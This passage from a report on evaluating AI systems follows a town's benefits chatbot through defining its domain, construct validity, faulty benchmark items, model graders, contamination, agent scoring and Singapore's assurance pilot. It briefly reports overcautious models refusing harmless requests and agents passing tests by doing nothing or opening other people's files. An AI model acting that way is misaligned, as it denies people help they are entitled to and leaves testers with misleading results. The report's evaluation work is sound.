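As with the red and blue parts, an overall score can hide failure in one group. A chatbot that answered every German question correctly and every other question wrongly would score 80% on a random sample, and the town might consider that a promising start. Separate results for the two groups would reveal the failure. But the "other languages" group combines several languages, so a chatbot that is good in English and useless in Arabic could still score fairly well on it. The town could split the group further, but it would have to collect more questions in each language.

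The sampling strategy relies on a pilot because the town has no chat records before launch. It has emails and front-desk notes, but people may ask a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to ask an official, and those who struggle with written German may never have sent an email. Even the 80 to 20 split is a guess, because the share of Ukrainian questions may rise if word gets around that the chatbot is good at Ukrainian.

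If the town later let the chatbot book appointments or look up a claim's status, this definition would no longer be enough, because the domain would also include the booking system, the claims database and the chatbot's access rights to both.

### Describing an open input space

The town can write its definition today, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether such a definition captures the differences between inputs that affect whether the chatbot fails. Language and topic are obvious candidates. It may matter just as much whether a question rests on a false assumption or leaves out a fact the answer depends on. Mock and colleagues note that someone has to label texts by hand before anyone can check how well they cover a domain, and that unlabeled information may be lost. They see some promise in using general-purpose models for this work.

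Schweighofer and colleagues define an input x as outside a domain if its probability p(x) is no greater than a small threshold ε. This definition is also hard to apply to the chatbot, because nobody can calculate p(x) directly. Apart from short, common questions, almost every message is unique, so counting exact repetitions would put most legitimate questions outside the domain. The tester has to group similar messages and count the messages in each group. The measure of similarity must be one under which the chatbot tends to succeed or fail on similar messages alike, and finding such a measure for open-ended text is a research problem.

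Conversations are harder to test than single prompts. Nessler and colleagues consider it possible to test an assistant statistically on typical first prompts. After that, dissatisfied users rephrase the question or add to it until they get what they want, and it is nearly impossible to predict what they will find. Testers can't simply replay recorded conversations, because if a new version of the chatbot answers the first question differently, the person's recorded second question may no longer make sense.

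For general-purpose models, records of real use can partly solve this problem. Weidinger and colleagues see promise in Anthropic's Clio and the Allen Institute for AI's WildBench as steps towards building tests from real interactions. A company with millions of users could draw conversations at random from last month's records and estimate how often its model had failed those users in that month. It would then have the sampling process that Nessler and colleagues call for, without having to describe the input space. But the town couldn't use that estimate for its chatbot unless it knew which of those conversations resembled its residents' questions, and for that it would again need a good measure of similarity.

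Researchers could test how precise a written definition is by giving it to two teams, having each collect its own test questions, and running both sets on the same chatbot. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the definition would be too vague to support a claim about how often the chatbot fails.

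## Turning requirements into criteria that can be measured

The town has now described which questions its chatbot should handle, but its main requirement, that the chatbot "gives correct advice", is still too vague to test. One official might pass an answer that quotes the regulation accurately, while another fails it for leaving out the deadline. "Safe", "fair" and "truthful" have the same problem. A tester can't observe unfairness directly, so they have to infer it from something they can observe, such as differences between the answers different people get.

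That inference may be wrong. Psychologists have the same problem when they test personality, and they developed the idea of construct validity to deal with it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that testers of generative models should learn from social scientists, who have spent over fifty years measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. The paper adapts a four-level framework from political science and illustrates it with the task of measuring how much a system's output demeans social groups.

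The background concept is everything people might mean by "demeaning". A tester narrows this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition of what to look for. For example, it might cover only women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and only certain patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. It also includes a rule for combining the findings, in this case adding up the counts for each pattern. The measurement instrument is the practical procedure, including the people who label the outputs, their instructions and any software that processes the results. Applying this procedure to a set of outputs produces the measurements.

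Separating the definition from the instrument helps testers locate a fault. The definition may have to change if disabled people object that calling them "inspirational" is demeaning too, but it can stay as it is if a software bug leaves one pattern out of the total. The separation also lets more people take part, since they can criticise a written definition without being able to read the scoring code.

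### What goes wrong without a definition

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, defined stereotypes in general terms but did not explain how to recognise one in a text. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding, and may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. A model's score therefore mixes several ideas of stereotyping, and nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed.

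Memorization, in which a model reproduces passages from its training data, raises similar questions. A tester has to decide whether to count anything the model might reproduce in any use or only what an attacker could extract efficiently, and whether a translated passage counts. The tester also has to set a minimum length, perhaps 30 or 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A 40-token passage from a novel would count under the first minimum but not the second. Either minimum could miss a name and phone number, which are short but may matter most for privacy. Using different rules, two companies could report very different memorization rates for the same model without either making a mistake.

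### Reliability and the kinds of validity

A test is reliable if it gives much the same result when a tester repeats it or changes something that shouldn't matter. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 2022 failure in which Google's LaMDA model gave different answers depending on whether a question about family used the word "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

The format of a prompt can also affect how models rank. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier benchmark study from Stanford. On four benchmarks, the average correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples. On ten others, the average was 0.74. Only three models were in both studies, so neither figure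 is precise.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, so researchers look for several kinds of evidence that it is valid. One kind is face validity, which means that the test looks reasonable to someone who knows the subject. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that a question about business etiquette in Japan lacked face validity because the supposedly better answer claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

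Content validity means that a test covers the important parts of a property and nothing else. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a task in which an AI agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget is sufficient. The scoring program checks only the cost, and it gave full marks to replies that reversed the budget decision.

Tests of the same property should also agree with each other, which is known as convergent validity. Desai and colleagues found that bias benchmarks often ranked models quite differently from one another, as did benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. Many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative, so a model that looks relatively unbiased on one benchmark may look biased on another. Both benchmarks may still be sound, because bias may have several parts that aren't correlated.

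Discriminant validity means that a test gives different results from tests of other properties. The bias benchmark BBQ appears to lack it. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

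A test has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the scores. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A public office that compared only the scores for refusing harmful requests would probably choose an overcautious chatbot.

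### How researchers built 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them further to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Two experts independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the study's percentages are approximate.

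The experts recorded how researchers had built each benchmark but did not test whether it measured the right thing, so the results show how often a mismatch could go unnoticed, not how often one occurred. About 78% of the papers defined the property they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from easily obtained sources, and another 27% took some. To score outputs, 81% relied at least partly on an exact match with the reference answer, which is the answer or rule used to judge whether an output is correct.

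Only 16% of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers could not tell whether one model had beaten another by more than chance. Just over half the papers presented some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

The review also shows that a benchmark's validity depends on what people claim from its scores. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of how well models solve such problems. They are more doubtful of it as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also did markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that the original problems were in some models' training data.

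### Faulty questions behind total scores

Even a well-defined benchmark can contain bad questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. Revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from the third-lowest score to the second-highest. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) points out that one or two poor questions can decide the ranking among the best models.

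Errors in a test can also change whether a system passes. Suppose a chatbot must score at least 90% and answers 94% of questions correctly, but 5% of the reference answers are wrong. If its errors never match a wrong reference answer, it will score about 0.94 × 0.95 = 89% and fail. The score alone wouldn't show whether the chatbot or the test was at fault.

To find faulty questions in a benchmark, a tester needs item-level data, meaning the text of each question, each model's response and the score it received. On a sound question, models that do well overall should succeed more often than weak ones. If the reverse happens, the question may be faulty. Truong and colleagues used this idea to select 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. Human reviewers confirmed faults in up to 84% of them, depending on the benchmark.

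Land and Bikel applied a more elaborate version to seven benchmarks and 114 models. For each question, they estimated the probability P that a model would give the reference answer:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the question, and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. When a is positive, c is the probability that the weakest models give the reference answer, and d is the probability for the strongest. Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the reference answer, so that answer is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving aside subjective ones, 95% had a wrong reference answer. However, a language model decided which answers were wrong by combining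 the judgements of several other models. If these models share an error, they may reject a correct answer.

When Land and Bikel inspected suspicious questions by hand, they found three common causes. Some benchmark makers had used a mechanical rule that favored an answer for its form, even when another served the reader better. Others had copied errors from older benchmarks. Some questions had no single best answer. *BenchMarker* (2026) found at least two writing flaws in 64% of the questions it covers from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark spanning 57 subjects. But a badly written question can still have the right reference answer, so this figure doesn't measure how many scores are wrong.

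A benchmark can also mislead even when every reference answer is correct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark for simple deduction. A typical question gives the facts that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, the groups largely matched the animal in the answer. The scores may therefore partly reflect which animals a model tends to name.

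The same paper calls for researchers to publish item-level data by default and presents an archive with more than 10 million responses. One objection is that developers could then train their models on the questions. The paper suggests withholding some questions or releasing them after a delay.

Statistical checks need many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. The town is unlikely to test that many, but it can ask a second benefits officer to answer each question without seeing the reference answer, and look into any disagreements.

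### Defining "gives correct advice"

The town could apply the four levels to its chatbot like this:

| Level | "Gives correct advice" |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that residents, officials and lawyers might mean by it, including advice that is accurate, complete, easy to understand or likely to get people the money they are entitled to |
| Systematized concept | An answer is correct if (a) everything it says about law and procedure agrees with the rules in force that day, (b) it includes every condition, document and deadline the resident needs for the step in question, and (c) where the outcome depends on a missing fact, it asks for that fact or explains how the outcome depends on it. All three conditions must hold. |
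| Measurement instrument | Questions from the pilot; two benefits officers who mark each answer separately, using written instructions with examples; a third officer who settles disagreements |
| Measurements | The share of correct answers in German and in other languages, and an overall figure that weights them 80 to 20 |

Requiring all three conditions to hold makes a large difference. Suppose each condition holds for 90 of 100 answers, and no answer fails more than one. The average across the conditions is 90%, but only 70 answers are correct by the town's definition. The stricter figure is more useful because an answer that states the rules accurately but omits the deadline can still cost someone a month's benefit.

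Condition (c) matters because many residents will ask whether they qualify without mentioning their income or household size. Xiao and Cai found a benchmark in which two questions gave the model identical input, but the reference answer to one was "No" and to the other a request for more information. A model that gave the same response to both would get one wrong. The town's officers need to agree in advance on when the chatbot should ask for more information.

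Even with a good definition, the scoring needs checking. Xiao and Cai examined a program that scored answers to 96 tax questions. The program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. When they corrected it and rescored the same answers, the share it accepted rose by over 80 percentage points for each of three models. Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks deliberately, so their findings don't show how common such errors are.

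The definition leaves out whether residents understand the advice, because officers can't judge that from the text alone. Weidinger and colleagues divide misinformation in a similar way. A tester can check factual accuracy from a model's outputs, but needs studies with participants to find out whether people believe a false statement, and has to examine the wider system to learn how it spreads. The town should make comprehension a separate criterion and test it with residents.

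In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues add that testers must define the context and the metric as carefully as the concept. The town's domain definition already supplies the context.

### When people disagree about the definition

Some properties, such as fairness, have no single right definition. More testing won't show which definition to use, and a tester who picks one may be imposing a personal view. Suppose the chatbot answers 95% of German questions correctly and 91% of the others. It is fair if fairness means at least 90% for each group, but unfair if it means a gap of no more than two percentage points. A chatbot that scores 80% for both groups is unfair by the first definition and fair by the second.

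A tester who avoids defining fairness still uses some definition of it, hidden in the scoring rules. Wallach and colleagues argue that an explicit definition lets the people affected push for particular meanings to be included. The maintainers of a test catalogue can therefore publish their definition, invite objections, and change it later. Weidinger and colleagues note, for example, that the idea of a car's crashworthiness expanded in Europe to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. If each definition has a version number, people can still interpret results from earlier tests.

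The residents who struggle with German matter most, but they are unlikely to comment on a published technical document. The town would have to ask them, preferably before it settles the definition.

Johnson goes further, arguing that evaluations should report distributions rather than single verdicts and state the assumptions behind them. Her own benchmark compares a model's answers on questions of value with the answers people gave in the World Values Survey. A distribution suits a question such as whose values a model's answers resemble, but the town has to decide whether to launch its chatbot. It can start by calculating the result under each serious definition. If the chatbot passes under all of them, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If not, someone with the authority has to choose a definition and defend it.

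### A checklist for a usable criterion

Bean and colleagues provide a checklist for people who build benchmarks. The version below adapts it to a single criterion in a test catalogue, and also draws on Wallach and colleagues and on Xiao and Cai.

1. A written definition sets out what the property includes and what it leaves out.
2. The definition names signs that a tester can observe, and a rule for combining them.
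3. The criterion refers to a stated application domain and sampling strategy.
4. Two qualified people who apply the instructions separately agree on nearly all outputs.
5. Testers have tried the scoring on deliberately wrong answers, which failed, and on correct answers in unusual wording, which passed.
6. Testers have compared the results with those of other tests, both of the same property and of properties that might explain the score.
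7. The tester keeps every question, output and verdict, so that others can look for faulty questions.
8. The score comes with an estimate of its uncertainty.
9. The definition has a version number and a named person who receives objections.

The town could do most of this with its own staff. Comparing the test with others is the hardest part, because convergent validity requires a second test that researchers have already validated. Desai and colleagues say that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated. When two tests of bias disagree, either may be wrong, or both may be right but measure different things. Wallach and colleagues add that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence of validity is enough, although high-stakes uses call for more.

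### The theory still missing

Researchers don't yet have a theory of which properties are single traits and which are collections of traits. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health. The five don't have to rise and fall together for the score to be useful. If bias is also a collection, we should expect weak correlations between bias benchmarks, and a catalogue needs a criterion for each part. If bias is a single trait, the same correlations suggest that some of the benchmarks are faulty.

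A property is also hard to separate from the method used to test it. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared property did. General ability may also explain part of the agreement, since a strong model tends to do well on many benchmarks.

Since 1959, psychologists have had a way to check whether scores reflect the property being tested or the test method. They measure several properties, each by several methods, and see whether the results group by property or by method. Existing AI benchmarks don't fit this design because their makers didn't vary properties and formats systematically. Researchers could build a set that does, for example by testing both legal accuracy and the handling of missing facts through multiple-choice questions, free-text answers and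 whole conversations. If the results grouped by format, the scores would mainly reflect how well models handle each format, and a catalogue shouldn't treat them as measures of two separate properties.

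## Deciding which outputs count as correct

The town plans to have two benefits officers mark every answer in its test. They can manage this for a few hundred answers, but not every time the town changes the model or its instructions. To test more often, the town needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones that takes less of the officers' time.

### The oracle problem

Software testers call the source of the right answer an oracle. For a payroll program, the oracle might be a hand calculation, and the tester only has to compare two numbers. The oracle problem is that many programs have no such source, or have one that is impractical to use for every test.

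Correct outputs are harder to define for language models because one question can have many acceptable answers. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that the people labelling the answers may disagree about which are correct. Many developers also build on a ready-made model without collecting labelled examples to train it, so they have none to set aside for testing.

Testers have five main options:

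| Method | Cost | Typical errors | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer key | Low once written | Fails correct answers in different words | Numbers, dates, multiple choice |
| Executable check | Moderate to write, low to run | Fails valid solutions its author didn't foresee, and passes faults it doesn't look for | Code, calculations, database changes |
| Expert rating with a rubric | High for every answer | Experts disagree or lack the knowledge to judge | Most text in the experts' field |
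| Metamorphic test | Low once written | Misses consistent mistakes and raises false alarms | Tasks where a change to the input has a predictable effect |
| Model grader | Low per answer, plus experts to check the grader | Favours some answers for the wrong reasons | Most text, after comparison with experts |

### Answer keys and executable checks

Grading by exact match to an answer key can miss most of what a model gets right. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer questions from flashcards used by German medical students. Ten physicians then assessed the answers to 3,800 questions. On 3,040 of these, no model reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word, so every model would have scored zero by exact match. The physicians judged 59% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers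 to those 3,040 questions correct. The researchers deliberately included many questions with no exact match, so the gap would be smaller in a random sample.

For code, a tester can run the output and see whether it works. This avoids the problem of wording, but the tests may be too narrow and reject code that does the task. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

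The town can use both methods for parts of its test. A program can check whether an answer contains the right deadline or form number, but not whether the advice around it is misleading.

### Expert ratings

Experts can judge free text using a rubric, a set of written scoring instructions. In the medical study, pairs of physicians agreed on an average of 84% of answers. Physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge, and the typical physician did so for about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest.

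Expert time is the main obstacle. *GDPval* (2025) compares models' work with that of professionals in various occupations. Its expert graders took over an hour on average per comparison and agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

Disagreement among experts also affects how testers evaluate cheaper methods. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label and compare a model grader with that label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied the grading of software descriptions, found that this can make the model appear to match or surpass people when the people disagree. The town should therefore keep both officers' original marks and report a model grader's results separately for answers where the officers agreed and answers where they didn't.

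### Metamorphic tests

In a metamorphic test, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, if a resident asks the same question in German and Turkish, the chatbot should list the same documents. If it doesn't, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. The tester can apply this rule to thousands of questions without knowing the right answers or writing reference answers.

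Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules from earlier research and tried 36 of them on three models, in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average. The researchers examined over 900 of these violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. Many of the false alarms arose because the program that changed the input had also changed its meaning. For example, it misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and even a person might not recognise the word.

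The questions came from datasets with known answers, so the researchers could also check which wrong answers the metamorphic tests missed. The model's first answer was wrong according to the dataset in about 37% of tests, but the metamorphic test raised an alarm in just over a quarter of those. A model that misunderstands a question often misunderstands the reworded version too. Another 11% of all tests raised an alarm even though the first answer was right, and some of these alarms revealed a fault in the second answer that the dataset could not have caught.

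These tests are therefore better at showing that something is wrong than at estimating how often a system is right. Terragni recommends that developers start with five to ten rules for their own system and check whether the failure rate changes after an update. That would suit the town, which could run the tests overnight and save its officers' time for the alarms.

### How well model graders agree with experts

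A model grader can read a whole answer and apply a rubric, but the simplest measure of its quality, the share of verdicts on which it agrees with people, can be misleading. If 90% of answers are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time without detecting a single fault. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the grader that passes everything, both are 0.9, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

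*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where graders choose the better of two answers, 85% agreement corresponded to a κ of only about 0.48. Part of this gap probably arises because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people had called a tie. The results also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether graders recognise objectively correct answers. A good result elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that a grader will grade outputs about housing benefit well.

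In medicine, the best of nine graders agreed with a panel of physicians almost as closely as the physicians agreed with one another. Philipp and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash had a κ of 0.69 against the panel's majority verdict, while individual physicians averaged 0.71 against the majority of their colleagues. The weakest grader reached only 0.33.

Researchers have found several biases in graders, and some matter more than others:

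- **Length.** Older studies found that graders favoured longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such effect in any of their 21 graders.
- **Position.** Some graders favour whichever answer comes first or second. Two of those graders had a strong position bias even though they gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so consistency is no proof of accuracy. Testers can show each pair in both orders, and the problem doesn't arise when a grader marks one answer at a time.
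- **Own answers.** In the medical study, four of five models passed their own answers more often than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth was stricter with itself.
- **Overconfidence.** Seven of the nine medical graders abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and two of the strongest never abstained, however hard the question.

An obvious remedy is to use several graders. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to computer break-ins, averages the scores of three AI graders made by different companies. It found little sign that the graders favoured their own model families. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with a security expert's, but only one expert took part.

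But several graders can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary model graders with two "decision models", which only choose among permitted answers and write no explanation. The decision models were often about as accurate, and cost from a sixteenth to less than a three-hundredth as much. But when a decision model was confident and wrong, the ordinary graders made the same mistake in 96% of cases for one decision model and 87% for the other. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about half the time. The medical study also found that its best panel of five graders was hardly better than Gemini 3 Flash alone. A second grader can reduce the bias towards one company's models, but its agreement with the first adds little evidence that a verdict is right.

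It also matters whether people or models wrote the answers used to compare the grader with the experts. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, a grader passed a statistical test of whether it could replace the expert on answers written by people, but failed it on answers written by models. This finding is tentative because few reviewers took part, but the town should still check its grader on the chatbot's answers rather than on old letters from its officials.

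### How grader errors change a score

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and a grader fails 5% of the correct answers and passes 30% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader passes 855 of the 900 correct ones and 30 of the 100 incorrect ones, so the measured pass rate is 88.5%.

The general formula appears in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

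p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here p is the reported pass rate, θ the true one, q₁ the share of good answers that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. In the example, q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.70.

The grader's error is 1.5 percentage points here, but it changes with the true pass rate. If only 60% of the answers were correct, the same grader would report 69%. Its errors cancel out at a true rate of about 86%, and it overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. With a threshold of 90%, a chatbot with a true rate of 92% would be expected to score 89.8% and fail.

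If the town knows the grader's error rates, it can reverse the calculation:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.885 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.90

To estimate those rates, officers have to mark a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. The sample must include enough bad answers to estimate how often the grader misses them. Uncertainty in the estimated rates also makes the corrected score uncertain.

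If officers are marking answers anyway, the town could use their marks alone as the test result. Lee and colleagues show that this is sometimes better than correcting an automated grader's scores. They examined seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, one grader was accurate enough. The town should therefore compare the two methods before it pays for a large automated test.

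*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to questions about statutes, provides a real example of grader errors. Two of its researchers checked the grader's verdicts against official answers and considered 72.0% of the tested answers correct, while the grader passed only 62.1%. The grader failed 15% of the good answers and passed about 3% of the bad ones. Many of the good answers it failed were accurate but not specific enough to pass. The town's definition requires completeness, so its officers might have agreed with the grader on some of these.

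The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through an example in which a grader passes 90% of the good answers from a system's old version but only 87% of those from the new one. The new version is really 2 percentage points better, but the grader's scores make it look 0.25 points worse. More test questions wouldn't help, because the error is not due to chance. The officers therefore have to mark a new sample after a major update.

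### Questions the model has already seen

Even with perfect grading, a test is unreliable if its questions were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. The model may repeat memorised answers, so its score no longer predicts how it will handle new questions. OpenAI gave contamination as another reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, since the leading models it tested could reproduce original human-written fixes from the benchmark.

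Testers can look for contamination in several ways. Someone with access to the training data can search it for passages from the test. Outsiders can check whether the model predicts the questions' exact wording suspiciously well, or whether it does much worse on new questions of the same kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that methods based on wording become less reliable when the training data contains a paraphrase of the test, and that no method can show that a benchmark will stay uncontaminated.

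These methods often fail in practice. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried them in 335 cases and got the right result in 201, or 60%. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes two causes of failure. In some audits, the comparison texts that the model has supposedly never seen differ from the test questions in other ways, such as their subject, so a difference in the model's behaviour doesn't prove that it has seen the questions. Other audits use too few questions to detect an effect, so a clean result is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen them.

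The alternative is to write new questions or keep them private, which takes expert time. In the medical study, nine of the physicians each had to assess five answers to each of 1,000 questions. At GDPval's rate of more than an hour per comparison, 200 comparisons would take one expert over five working weeks. New questions also have to be replaced once they become public, and the next set may be easier or harder, so scores are hard to compare over time. If the questions stay private, outsiders can't look for faulty ones. The testers also have to send them to the model, so they need assurance that its provider won't train on them.

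The town is in a relatively good position because its questions will come from its own pilot. It doesn't matter if the housing-benefit regulations were in the model's training data, since the model is supposed to have learned them. But the town has to keep the test questions and the officers' reference answers private.

### Scoring an agent's result and its steps

Testers can score an AI agent by the result of its actions, the steps that led to it, or both. If an agent is supposed to book an appointment, a program can check whether the calendar contains the right entry. This check takes little work and lets the agent pass however it made the booking.

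A correct result doesn't prove that the agent did its job. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. This can happen when the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged, for example because the airline's rules forbid what the customer wants. An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way, such as by opening other people's files.

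Scoring an agent's steps can reveal these problems and show where the agent went wrong, but it takes more work. A tester who accepts only one sequence of steps will also fail agents that found another good one. SecRespond instead scores an agent at a series of checkpoints.

Testers also have to judge steps in context. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's agent, which takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A check of the result would show only that the order matches the cart. Only someone who reads the whole conversation can tell whether the agent dealt with the allergy before placing the order.

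The company's automated test missed most problems of this kind. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the test flagged none. The model grader was only partly responsible. It recorded possible faults in 125 of the 220 conversations in a larger set, but its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. Of 114 notes about the cart or order confirmation, 113 were filed under tone of voice. None of the notes could make a conversation fail the test, because the final verdict depended only on technical breakdowns and a few fixed checks. The study covers only one product, but it suggests that developers who test their scoring with deliberately wrong answers should check the final verdict as well as the grader's notes.

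For most agents, a sensible test combines both kinds of scoring. If the town's chatbot later books appointments, a program could check the calendar entry and confirm that the chatbot opened no other resident's file. A human or model grader could then read the conversation to see whether the resident agreed to the time.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The pilot that matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms shows how testers choose among these methods under ordinary constraints. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, launched it in February 2025. The applications had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application. Ten of the pairings were:

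| Tester | Organisation | Application | A risk the organisation prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advai | Checkmate | Checking of scams and online claims | Attackers getting fraudulent messages labelled as authentic |
| AIDX | Fourtitude | Customer-service chatbot | Offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities in Malaysia |
| AIDX | Synapxe | Health assistant | Content that could harm a user's wellbeing |
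| Fairly AI | MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Unfair bias |
| Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Changi Airport | Visitor chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions |
| Parasoft | NCS | Coding assistant | Poor or insecure code |
| PwC | Standard Chartered | Drafting of emails to wealthy clients | Breaking rules on investment advice |
| QuantPi | Unique | Investment research assistant | Inaccurate or irrelevant results |
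| Resaro | Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Wrong amounts, dates or names |
| Softserve | Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or recommendations for follow-up |

The other seven applications came from ultra mAInds (tested by AIDX and Aiquris), HTX (Knovel), a European financial firm (LatticeFlow), the bank UOB (PwC), the drug company MSD (Resaro), an insurer (Verify AI) and a manufacturer (Vulcan). Inaccuracy was the most common concern, in 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were the next most common, each in nine applications.

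Most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs needed a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. Deciding what to test took much of the time and left little for running the tests. Most testers used model graders, usually with human reviewers to check them.

No organisation had the right test data ready, and 13 of the 17 said finding or creating it was a major challenge. Changi General Hospital had old patient records, but someone had to annotate them before an automated test could use them. Verify AI had a language model generate questions from the document that its client's road-safety chatbot used. This is quick, but every question has an answer in the document and probably uses wording similar to the document's, which can make the test easier than real use.

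The hospital's test shows how to rely less on model graders. Softserve assessed the final summary and also compared the facts the application had extracted with a doctor's version. It then used a simple program to work out the correct recommendation for those facts under the medical guideline. If the final recommendation was wrong, the testers could see whether the application had misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

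The foundation and IMDA did not ask for the test results, so the pilot documents what testing involved and how much work it took, but not which methods found the most faults.

### When the judges cannot check the answer

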